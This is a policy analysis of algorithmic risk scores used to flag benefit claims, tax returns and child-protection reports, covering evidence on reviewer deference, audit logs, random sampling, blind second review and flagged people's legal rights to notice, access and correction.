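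The tool influenced the staff's decisions but did not determine them. As before, they investigated about 45% of reports, but that included a larger share of the riskiest reports and a smaller share of the rest. The system also labelled the highest-scoring reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. Staff still declined to investigate a third of these reports, and 43% of those labelled mandatory because of the fault.

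Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the families they investigated in the first group later received services, compared with 15% in the second. For scores that were too high, the difference appeared only at the very top of the scale.

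This is good evidence against blind obedience, but weaker evidence about commission errors. Staff investigated 57% of the families whose mandatory label was wrong, well above the overall rate of 45%. Many of these families probably had correct scores just below the cut-off, so it is unclear how many investigations the wrong label caused. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was accurate about the child.

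In a follow-up study of the same tool, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that disparities were substantially smaller when staff made decisions with the score than they would have been under the algorithm alone, and concluded that human discretion can limit the harm from algorithmic errors.

A randomised trial can show more directly whether the score helps. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran one covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They randomly chose the families for whom a team of about five workers could see the score. The team then had to reach a unanimous decision. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

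Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, and narrowly met that threshold. The number of investigations did not change, and workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but they chose better among children with similar scores. Their notes referred more often to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and let them concentrate on what was new.

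If that is right, the workers used the score without deferring to it. However, the main result is only just significant, and the researchers have corrected earlier drafts. They withdrew a claim that the tool significantly reduced disparities in harm between groups, after tracing it to a software error. They also removed 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings where nobody looked at the score. Including them had made it seem that workers with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children.

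Workers in another American trial did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Their task resembles the triage of benefit claims, except that the supervisor sees the score and makes the selection. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no sign that access widened racial disparities. The fall in reports suggests that supervisors were right, on average, to act on the scores, but it does not show how many families they separated because of a wrong score.

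Haim and Vaithianathan found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Because of a technical limitation, a county in the western United States could display scores in its morning meetings but not in its afternoon meetings. The researchers compared about 130,000 decisions from 2020 to 2023. When the score was available, staff investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation, but they treated high-risk reports much as they did without it. The effects were small and faded with time.

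In that county, then, the score mainly reassured people. This may have spared many families a pointless visit. It is also how an omission error would begin, since a worker who sees a low score has a reason to look less closely at the allegation. (Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Colorado tool, and so has an interest in how such tools perform, though this study hardly flatters them.)

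### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because Jabbour and colleagues looked at cases where the software was wrong, while the child protection trials averaged over all cases. A tool could harm decisions in the cases where it is wrong and still improve them on average. Suppose advice raises a reviewer's accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 12 points when it is wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, her overall accuracy rises by 5.6 points. But only 30% of the flagged claims in the example really are wrong, so the same reactions would lower her accuracy on those claims by 5.4 points. A good average result in child protection therefore gives a benefits agency whose flags are mostly false little reason to expect the same.

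The rest probably depends on the reviewers and their working conditions. Expertise protects people against some errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to prevent this.

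It also matters whether the reviewer has information that the model lacks, because a reviewer who sees only the data that produced the flag has nothing to check it against. The Allegheny staff had heard the allegation and could open the family's records, which still had the correct data. A benefits reviewer who asks for bank statements gets independent evidence too. The Allegheny staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

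Reviewers can spot a score that is too low more easily than one that is too high. A low score looks odd next to a report of serious injuries, but a high score is hard to refute from a thin file, where the absence of evidence proves little. This may be why the Allegheny staff corrected fewer scores that were too high. Fraud flags are also hard to refute, since a claimant can seldom prove that she is not hiding anything.

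High stakes encourage people to take care, but in fraud work the stakes for the reviewer and the claimant differ. A wrong refusal may leave the claimant unable to pay her rent, while the reviewer is more likely to get into trouble for approving a fraudulent claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on automated advice. The Colorado teams discussed each family together, and the tool helped most with the complicated cases. A reviewer who works alone with a daily quota of flagged claims is closer to the conditions that encourage automation bias.

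### Whether agencies can rely on human oversight

Many laws and policies assume that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such documents and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode risk assessments, often to jail people whom the tool recommended releasing, and were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Explaining the output did not reliably help and sometimes led people to trust wrong advice more.

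Green thinks these policies fail to help and also do harm, by making faulty systems look safe and by shifting blame from the managers who chose a system to the junior staff who operate it. Respondents to the Dutch consultation had the same worry about individual assessors. Green also criticises official guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful oversight. Green argues that if an agency distrusts its algorithm so much that it wants staff to override it regularly, it should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

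Green would replace this reliance on individuals with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify in writing using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

The best reply comes from the child protection trials, which Baron, Grimon and their colleagues reported after Green's article appeared. Green judged oversight largely by whether people correct an algorithm's errors. But an agency has to choose cases with or without the tool, so it matters just as much whether people do better with it, and in Colorado they apparently did. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and better than they would have done if required to investigate every family above a threshold. These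 estimates rest on modelling, because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone.

The reply shows that human oversight can work, so Green's pessimism is too sweeping. But it does not show that oversight works wherever an agency has a person review flagged cases. The Colorado workers decided in teams, knew what the score left out, and had practised on examples where following it would have been a mistake. Green would keep human review but require evidence for it. The trials support that requirement because they show that an agency can gather such evidence during ordinary casework. The Colorado trial took 17 months, and staff still decided every case.

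## Records, random samples and review procedures that make flags auditable

The Colorado researchers could measure the score's effect because they knew each family's score, whether the team could see it and what the team decided. An agency that keeps only the result of each review cannot reconstruct this information later.

### What to record for each case

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation of a model often gives a regulator too little information to judge whether an organisation acted lawfully. They treat automated decision-making as a process that involves people as well as software, starts before any particular decision and continues after it. An organisation should break this process into its technical and organisational parts and work out which records each part needs, so that others can review individual decisions as well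 as the whole process. The approach comes from administrative law, which has long been used to review the decisions of human officials.

Some of these records cover the flagging system as a whole, including why the agency chose its target, who set the threshold and what the tests found. The rest cover individual cases. The log entry below is for an invented claim from the 100,000-claim example, where the threshold is 15%.

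| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and time of scoring | No. 61204, 3 March, 09:14 |
| Input data | Copy of the 40 details the model used, with the source of each |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Score and threshold | 19%, against a threshold of 15% |
| Route to review | Model's flag (other options: random sample, official's choice, tip-off) |
| Reason the system gave | Declared rent is high for the area |
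| What the reviewer saw | Claim file first; score and reason after her first judgement |
| First judgement | Claim correct, 5 March, 10:41 |
| Time spent | 38 minutes |
| Outcome | Claim correct; tenancy agreement confirms the rent |
| Effect on the claimant | Had to send one document; payment two days late |
| Later correction | None by 5 September |

The agency needs to keep a copy of the original input data because files change. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on human checks of algorithms, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud. If a reviewer corrects the comma and the agency keeps only the corrected file, an auditor will find a flag with no apparent cause.

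The agency should keep the data, model version, score and threshold for unflagged claims too. Without these records, an auditor cannot compare a flagged claimant with similar people whom the model passed. The agency should also keep the log for at least as long as someone can appeal or sue, which may be much longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum. Germany's Fiscal Code already requires something similar of companies that make tax software, which must test each new version before use and keep the test record and a program listing for five years.

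With the stored data and the old model, an auditor can change one detail of a claim and see whether the flag disappears. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies this test to software that ranks job applicants. It replaces an applicant's protected characteristics with those of the favoured group, scores the application again and checks whether the result changes, which takes only two runs of the model per case. On a public dataset of American incomes, checking the 5% of decisions that the method ranked as most suspicious found 55% of the people it counted as harmed, against 6% for a check guided by group membership alone. That comparison is biased in the method's favour, because it counts people as harmed only if the same rescoring changes their result. The method also misses any stand-in for race or age that the auditor did not think to change.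 Still, an auditor could use it to tell a claimant of 60 whether she would have escaped the flag at 40, which nobody can work out from the outcome of her review.

If another department obtains a log of suspicions, its staff may keep treating a claimant as a suspect after a reviewer has cleared her. The agency should therefore store the log separately from its casework files, allow only auditors to see it and delete it on a fixed date.

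### Missing records at the Dutch tax authority

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax authority about the tools it uses to select taxpayers for attention. The regulator's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) summarises the answers, which covered more than 100 tools, the oldest from about 1994. For more than 15%, the tax authority did not know what year it had started using the tool. For over a quarter, it did not know or did not state how many selection rules the tool contained.

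The criteria came from general experience in 40% of the tools and from statistical analysis in fewer than 10%. In almost 15%, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from. Staff had tested only a very small number of the tools for bias.

The figures are rough, because departments interpreted some questions differently and the tax authority later said it had further documents that were unfinished or not yet in use. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that for many older tools the tax authority could not show that it had ever examined the risk of discrimination. It asked for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, to test every tool against the law. It also asked whether a flag in one year leads to flags in later years. The tax authority can answer this only by linking its records across years.

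### Checking claims that the model passed

Even a perfect log cannot reveal errors in claims that nobody opened. In the example, reviewers find 1,500 errors among the 5,000 flagged claims, and another 1,500 lie undiscovered among the 95,000 unflagged ones. Suppose the agency picks 1,000 of the unflagged claims at random and examines them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. It should find about 16 errors, a miss rate of 1.6%. For n checks and an error rate of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

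margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

which comes to about 0.8 percentage points. Applied to all 95,000 claims, this means roughly 1,500 missed errors, give or take 730, so the model's recall lies somewhere between 40% and 66%. That is a wide range, but without the sample the agency could not have ruled out 10% or 100%.

Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, and 4,000 would be nearly as much work as reviewing all the flagged claims. But too small a sample can be falsely reassuring. If the agency checked only 100 unflagged claims, it would find no errors about one time in five. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors, they rule out only error rates above 3 ÷ n, so after 100 clean checks there could still be as many as about 2,850 missed errors.

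Comparing groups also takes more checks. In the earlier example, the model flagged group A three times as often as group B and missed 500 errors in A and 1,000 in B. A sample of 1,000 would include about 5 of the errors in A and 11 of those in B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The agency would need to check about 2,600 unflagged claims from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. It could spread these checks over several years.

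All these figures depend on the reviewers being right, and their mistakes matter much more in a random sample than among flagged claims. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong claims and wrongly find fault with 10% of correct ones. In the sample of 1,000, they would catch 14 of the 16 real errors and find fault with 98 correct claims. The agency would record 112 errors and conclude that its model had missed more than 10,000, about seven times the true number. So a second person has to check every error found in the sample before the agency counts it, preferably after the claimant has had a chance to reply.

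Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises the tax authority to use a random sample as a reference to check whether its tools select some group too often. The tax authority should also be able to show that its tools help it find more violations than random checks alone, or find them more efficiently. This is a reasonable minimum for any agency. DWP can claim to meet it for advances, but not yet for Targeted Case Review.

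Expertise may be harder to find than staff time. Drouen and colleagues found that even large Dutch agencies with enough technical specialists lacked expertise on discrimination, and recommended that agencies work with academics on a common way to validate their tools.

### The burden of a random check

Of the 1,000 people in the sample, 984 have made a correct claim, and the agency had no reason to suspect any of them. The check is a burden on them, although random selection at least does not keep picking the same kinds of people. The agency can reduce the burden by continuing to pay the claim during the check, looking first at records it already holds, and telling people that they were chosen at random. But it cannot make the check much less thorough than the review of a flagged claim, because it would then find fewer errors and underestimate how many the model missed.

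For decades, the IRS's random audits went through tax returns line by line. The agency planned a large new round for 1994 returns but cancelled it in 1995 after members of Congress objected to the cost and intrusion. A less burdensome programme replaced it, starting with 2001 returns. It drew on information the IRS already had, so some taxpayers needed little or no contact with an examiner. Elzayn and colleagues' study of racial disparities depended on random audits from this programme.

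Random checks also take up reviewers' time. If the agency replaced its 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged claims with random ones, it would find about 16 errors and miss at least 150, since the claims it replaced score 15% or more. Spreading the sample over a year would be better. If the agency scores a similar batch of claims every month, 84 random checks a month would add up to a sample of about 1,000 and use less than 2% of its reviewers' time.

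### Combining targeting with sampling

An agency can sample some unflagged claims more heavily than others. In the threshold table, the 5,000 claims just below the cut-off contain 500 errors, the next 10,000 contain 400 and the last 80,000 contain 600. If the agency samples about 145, 190 and 665 claims from these three bands, it should find 27 errors, compared with 16 if it sampled 1,000 claims evenly. The margin of error on the estimated total number of errors narrows only from 730 to about 640, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 80,000 lowest-scoring claims.

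Peter Henderson, Daniel Ho and colleagues worked with the IRS on a design that goes further, which they published in 2023. It has no sharp cut-off. The IRS would group tax returns by how much unpaid tax a model predicts and give the higher groups a greater chance of audit, but every return would have some chance. To estimate the total for the whole population, it would then weight each audited return by

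1 ÷ (its chance of audit),

so that a return with a one-in-200 chance counts 200 times. In tests on past random audits, the design found about as much unpaid tax as methods meant only to find money, and it also gave an unbiased estimate of how much tax went unpaid overall.

The weights can make such estimates unstable, because one error found in a return with a one-in-1,000 chance of audit adds 1,000 errors to the estimated total. The design also doesn't help if auditors look for the wrong kind of error. If they look only for overclaimed credits, neither the targeted nor the random part of the sample will reveal people who claimed too little.

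An advantage of this design for individuals is that two people with almost identical scores have almost identical chances of an audit, whereas a strict threshold may send only one of them to a reviewer. The log must record each person's chance of an audit because the estimate depends on it.

### Keeping the flag from steering the reviewer

Random checks measure what the model missed, but not whether its flags sway reviewers. Four procedures can help with that, and an agency can use them together.

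The simplest procedure is to mix the random cases into the ordinary queue without marking them. If they arrived in a separate pile, reviewers might assume there was little to find, much as Jabbour's clinicians missed more when they knew the software had abstained. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends adding random people to the queue so that assessors cannot trust the algorithm blindly. But mixing does little to change what reviewers expect, since adding even 1,000 random claims to the 5,000 flagged ones would lower the share with errors only from 30% to 25%. The procedure also fails if reviewers can tell the cases apart, such as when only the flagged files come with a reason.

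Another procedure is to have the reviewer read the file and record a provisional finding before she sees the score and the system's reason. She can then change her finding, but the log keeps both versions. If reviewers often switch from "correct" to "wrong" after seeing a high score and rarely switch the other way, the agency has evidence that the score is influencing them. This procedure would also partly resolve the conflict between DWP's practice of hiding flags and the Dutch view that officials should understand the selection. The reviewer reads the file with an open mind and can still notice later if the model keeps making the same mistake.

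The evidence for this procedure is encouraging but mixed. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they took an AI's advice on the ingredients of meals, including asking for their own answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective versions least. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. An agency that mainly fears false findings may accept less agreement with correct flags, since most of its flags are false. The procedure cannot remove the suspicion that comes from knowing that somebody flagged the file.

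In a blind second review, another official judges the same file without knowing the first finding. The review should include cases the first reviewer cleared as well as those where she found an error, because people appeal only findings of error. In the earlier example, 21% of careful reviewers' findings of error were against people whose claims were correct, compared with 44% for deferential reviewers. Reviewing 100 of an office's findings of error again would estimate its share with a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the careful office from the deferential one if the second reviewers judge correctly.

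The second reviewer has to work blind, because context can sway even experts. In a 2006 study, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, along with a false story suggesting that the prints did not match. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The study was tiny, but these experts were contradicting their own judgments of the same evidence. Even blind reviewers may share a mistake, such as a wrong reading of the benefit rules, so their agreement does not prove them right.

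Who does the checking also matters. In American food assistance, federal staff recheck part of the random sample of cases that each state reviews. In 2015 the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that states had been explaining away errors in the sample instead of reporting them. The department published no national error rate for that year or the next because it could not rely on the data. States had money at stake then and will soon have much more, so a second review inside the same office would be a weak safeguard.

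Planted cases let an agency check reviewers' decisions against a known right answer. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then show the screener whether she caught them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a similar exercise that it calls mystery shopping, in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff notice. A benefits agency could test for commission errors by writing a correct claim and attaching an alarming flag to it, and for omission errors by writing a claim with an obvious mistake and leaving it unflagged.

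The agency should plant both kinds. The one remedy that worked for Wolfe's group, frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms, so planting only frauds might make reviewers too suspicious. Realistic files take time to write, and staff may learn to recognise them. The agency also has to stop each test before a reviewer writes to a real bank or landlord. And the exercise measures only how reviewers handle situations its designers thought of.

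### What the checks would cost

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose the agency's 25 reviewers each spend 150 hours a month on files, at 45 minutes a file. A moderate programme might look like this.

| Check | Cases a month | Hours a month | Fault it can reveal | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged claims, with a recheck of any errors found | 84 | 70 | Errors the model missed | Deference to the flag |
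| First judgement before the score | 1,000 | 50 | Findings that change to fit the score | Suspicion from knowing that there is a flag |
| Blind second review | 200 | 150 | False findings and errors the first reviewer missed | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Planted claims | 25 | 69 | Wrong answers where the right one is certain | Problems the test files do not imitate |

The total is 339 hours, or about 9% of the reviewers' time. With no extra staff, the agency would review about 450 fewer flagged claims a month and miss at least 68 errors it would otherwise have found. But if the checks helped a deferential office lower its false findings from 30% of correct claims to 10%, about 700 fewer people a month would face a false finding.

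Recording a first judgement on every flagged claim would take another 200 hours. Recording one for only a random fifth would take less time and be more informative, because the agency could compare the findings for those claims with the findings for the rest.

The planted claims would measure the office's performance, but not each reviewer's. Each reviewer would get only 12 a year, half of them correct claims, and one or two wrong answers out of six could be bad luck. Disciplining reviewers on this basis would be unfair and would probably make them more timid.

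### Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code

Germany has put several of these checks into law. Since January 2017, tax offices there have been able to process returns fully automatically, with a risk management system that picks out the ones an official must check by hand, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires at least that

1. the tax office selects a sufficient number of cases at random for a comprehensive review by officials,
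2. officials examine the cases that the system picks out,
3. officials can choose cases for a comprehensive review themselves, and
4. the authorities regularly review whether the system is meeting its objectives.

The first rule gives German tax offices ongoing information about cases that the software would have passed. The second prevents software from settling a flagged return alone, but an official can still approve whatever the system suggests. The third lets an experienced inspector catch something the model misses. It also reintroduces her prejudices, so the tax office should record her choices separately and keep them out of the random sample.

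The Code's wording has three weaknesses. It does not define a "sufficient" number, although 100 checks and 4,000 checks can be used to answer very different questions, as the arithmetic for benefit claims shows. The objectives in the fourth rule concern consistent and lawful taxation, which should include equal treatment, but the provision does not expressly require a test for discrimination. It also does not require anyone outside the tax administration to carry out the regular review.

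The same provision forbids the authorities to publish details of the system if this could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. In a 2015 statement for the German judges' association, before the law passed, Lutter and Kreth criticised the secrecy of the system and of the internal instructions for handling types of case. They also argued that the reform as a whole shifted too much of the legislature's role to the executive.

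There is good reason to keep some details secret, since taxpayers who know that the system ignores deductions below a certain amount can keep their deductions just under it. That reason does not apply to the results, because nobody can evade tax by learning that random checks found errors in 2% of the returns the system passed, or that it selects pensioners twice as often as other people. The ban applies only to details whose publication could do harm, so it appears to allow publishing such figures.

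### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) is a Dutch guide to the reviewer's side of the process. The final version appeared in July 2025 after a public consultation on the draft, and it covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. It does not settle when an output counts as a decision or when its effects are significant, so an agency cannot use it to determine whether a flag falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. It helps with the narrower problem of whether a human check is real.

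The draft mostly lists questions for an organisation to ask itself, such as whether assessors have information that the algorithm lacks, how many cases they must finish each day, how often they reject the algorithm's output, and what happens to them when they do. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns about small features of the screen. A red risk score can imply guilt, and a list sorted by town may lead staff to investigate more people from Amsterdam than from Zoetermeer. An agency can check whether the sorting has this effect if it logs the order of its queue.

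The guide rightly treats the rate at which assessors reject the output as a starting point for inquiry, since a low rate may mean that the flags are good or that nobody dares to disagree. In a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, the handbook told staff that the software recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them not to correct the profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely made corrections, and the log meant to make the system accountable had discouraged them from doing so.

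Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges this chilling effect and says organisations can limit it through how they carry out and explain the monitoring. An agency could, for example, report results by office instead of by person and require a written reason for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting one. The regulator also says in its guide that the organisation, not the assessor, remains responsible for the whole process. An assessor who notices that the algorithm flags too many people with a certain level of education should be able to report it, but finding such patterns should not be her job.

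The guide's weakness is that organisations answer its questions themselves. It sets no minimum time per case or number of test cases, sensibly, because a parking fine and a child protection referral need different amounts of care. But the Dutch agencies that told Drouen and colleagues that flags did not influence their staff could sincerely give favourable answers to most of the questions. An outsider would need the second reviews, planted cases and logs to find out whether the agencies were right.

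### Evaluation as part of due process

American agencies may have a constitutional duty to gather such evidence. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, start from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes something away, courts weigh

- the person's interest,
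- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive her of it, and how much other safeguards would help, and
- the government's interest, including the cost.

Nobody can weigh the risk of a wrongful deprivation without knowing how often it happens. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that the due process test always implied a duty to evaluate, and that an agency that adopts AI without evaluation probably violates due process and acts arbitrarily under administrative law. They also argue that lawsuits by a few claimants cannot replace evaluation, because a system that handles claims in bulk can make too many mistakes too quickly.

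Michigan's fraud system supports their case. It accused nearly 40,000 people, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. A blind review of 100 accusations would have exposed an error rate like that within days. Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure whether people or software pose the greater risk of error, not to leave every decision to people. People make mistakes too, and in 2023 American states mishandled nearly half of their refusals of food assistance or failed to give adequate notice. A review of the software alone would not show which risk is greater.

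A large agency can measure quality routinely even when it is short of money. Ho and colleagues cite the IRS, which evaluated its telephone help service as it added machine assistance. However, it is easier to tell whether a caller got the right answer than whether a claimant is hiding income.

Random samples and blind reviews would give a court much better figures than the reversal rates considered in *Mathews*. The Court's remark there that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of whether a procedure is fair is a legal objection to relying on such figures. But the rates, which were for decisions to stop disability benefits, covered only people who had appealed, so they had the same selection problem as an agency's other records. The Court also held that the risk of error should be judged across the general run of cases, which random samples measure.

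The argument is strongest where a flag leads to a wrongful refusal or stops a payment before anyone has reviewed the claim. It is much weaker for a claimant who sends in one document and gets her money two days late, because a court may find that the state has not deprived her of anything. In her case, a duty to evaluate the flag would have to come from a statute like Germany's.

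## How people who are flagged could learn of the flag and challenge it

A claimant who sends in one document and gets her money two days late usually doesn't learn that a model picked her claim. To complain, she would first have to know about the flag and the reason for it. She would then need to see the data behind it, correct any mistakes and find someone with the power to put things right. An agency could make each of these steps possible when it selects her case, when it issues the final decision or after it clears her.

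### Notice

Telling people as soon as they are flagged lets honest people gather their documents before a reviewer asks, but it also warns dishonest ones. Somebody who requests an advance in a false name could drop the request, try again with different details and gradually learn which ones get through. Early notice therefore suits checks for mistakes better than checks for fraud. People should also get early notice whenever a flag could stop a payment, which is why HMRC now gives Child Benefit claimants a month's warning.

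An agency could tell people they were flagged by adding one sentence to the final decision letter, which it has to send anyway. The Dutch data protection authority made this notice a condition of selecting cases by risk, but the agencies the government surveyed do not give it. Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament, reports that some of them are now working on it. The ministry is also studying whether to change general administrative law, and promised parliament an update in October 2026.

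Most flagged people would hear about the flag only if the agency wrote to them after clearing them. In the example of 100,000 claims, careful reviewers clear 3,300 of the 5,000 flagged claimants, and 3,150 of those have correct claims. A letter could explain that a computer system selected the claim and that a reviewer found nothing wrong. If one recipient in twenty phoned for ten minutes, the calls would take 28 hours a month, less than 1% of the reviewers' time. The letter would worry some people needlessly. Where an agency hides flags from its reviewers, as DWP does for advances, the software would have to add the explanation to the letter after the reviewer has decided.

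The Dutch agencies also told researchers that they do not keep or share their risk selections. The ministry welcomes this because a suspicion that is not stored cannot be held against someone later. But once an agency deletes a selection, it cannot tell the person about it or show it to a court. A log open only to auditors would avoid both problems.

### The passenger-records ruling

The fullest account of what a flagged person should be able to find out comes from a court ruling on air passenger data. Airlines flying into or out of the EU must send booking data on every passenger, such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with lists of wanted people and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A human rights association challenged the Belgian law requiring this, and Belgium's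 constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), case C-817/19, the EU court upheld the underlying EU directive but read strict limits into it.

In 2018 and 2019, the staff who checked the software's matches rejected at least five of every six as wrong. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, about the same as that of DWP's journal-message tool, but a false flag here means suspicion of a serious crime.

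The Court held that a member of staff must review every match individually, using clear and objective criteria that let her check whether the passenger may really be involved in a serious offence and whether the match results from discrimination. She may pass the match to the police only if she finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. If she and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer her conclusion. The unit must also document the automated processing and her review. Its selection criteria must account for circumstances that point to innocence.

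The passenger must be able to understand how the selection criteria, the program and the review criteria work, so that she can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to sue. The authorities need not show her the criteria before she sues. If she does sue, the court must be able to examine them, and so must she, unless state security is at stake. The data protection authority can also inspect them.

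This is a sensible compromise that treats a match as something a person might reasonably want to contest. But the judges did not specify when a passenger must be told of a match, or whether the unit has to inform people it clears. A traveller who is unaware of a match has no reason to sue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommends in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) that passengers receive comprehensive information, with exceptions set out in clear rules. Nearly three years after the judgment, the board still found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" among member states.

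### The objection to self-learning systems

The Court also ruled out machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges added that if nobody can work out why a program produced a match, staff cannot review it properly and the passenger cannot show that it discriminated against her.

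The argument from the word "pre-determined" does not apply to a model that staff train, test and then freeze before use, but the argument about remedies might, because a frozen neural network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, describes the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. This narrower reading seems better, since the Court's words cover systems that change "without human intervention or review". Neither argument should rule out a logistic regression with fixed weights that an auditor can read one by one.

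The ruling binds only passenger information units. But the judges based their argument about remedies on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies whenever national authorities carry out EU law, so people flagged by other systems can try the same argument.

### Reasons and access after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after a credit check. The credit agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had weighted certain details about her equally, but the profile the phone company relied on rated her as not creditworthy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency had to explain how it reached that profile. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

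An explanation of this kind would work well for flags. The claim in the example log scored 19%, against a threshold of 15%, and the system listed high rent as the reason. Suppose the rent added 0.6 to the claim's total, z. Without it, z would fall from −1.45 to −2.05 and the score to 11%, so the system would not have flagged the claim. The agency could tell the claimant that it would not have selected her if her rent had been typical for the area. If she learns this at selection, she can send her tenancy agreement at once. Learning it with the final decision helps her decide whether to appeal, and learning it after clearance lets her know what may cause another flag. Software can produce the explanation by scoring the claim again, so each one takes little extra work once somebody has built and tested the function.

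However, a person who was only flagged may not be entitled to an explanation. The Court tied that right to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it depends on whether the flag is such a decision. The GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases", so an agency may explain other flags but does not have to. Article 86 of the AI Act would not give a right to an explanation to most people whom a reviewer clears.

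The judgment helps them more by what it confirms about the ordinary right of access, which does not depend on Article 22. Anyone can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, to check that the data are correct and that the organisation uses them lawfully. The judges indicated that this covers a profile the organisation has generated itself. A claimant whom the reviewer clears should therefore be able to obtain her score, and probably the flag, but not an account of how the model produced them. She can ask at any stage. If 100 flagged people a month did so and each request took two hours, the agency would spend 200 hours a month, or about 5% of its reviewers' time. An automatic download would take much less staff time.

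Organisations often cite trade secrets to refuse access. An Austrian law generally allowed this, but the EU Court of Justice held that a regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case, so member states cannot decide the outcome in advance. This should prevent an agency from refusing access just because a private supplier wants to keep its model confidential.

The GDPR lets countries pass laws that allow agencies to refuse access in order to protect their fraud checks. Britain kept this power, and its Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exemption that fits triage almost exactly. Government departments and councils can withhold the risk classification they give somebody when looking for tax evasion or false claims on public money, to the extent that disclosure would stop the system from working effectively. They may therefore lawfully refuse to tell a claimant whether a model flagged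 her.

### Correction and remedy

Correction is most valuable before anything happens to the claimant. A parent who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin could have kept her Child Benefit if she had seen HMRC's flight data first. After a reviewer clears a claim, a correction can still prevent the next flag, but only if it reaches the model's data. If the reviewer notes the right rent in the case file but the wrong figure stays in the source database, the model may select the same claim again. If bad data caused 200 of the false flags, correcting it would save 150 hours of reviews each time the agency scored those claims, which could be more time than the corrections take.

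The claimant can correct the rent figure in her record, but she cannot prove that a score of 19% is wrong, because it is a prediction and has no true value to check it against. If she objects that the model gives rent too much weight, she is challenging the agency's policy and needs a different procedure.

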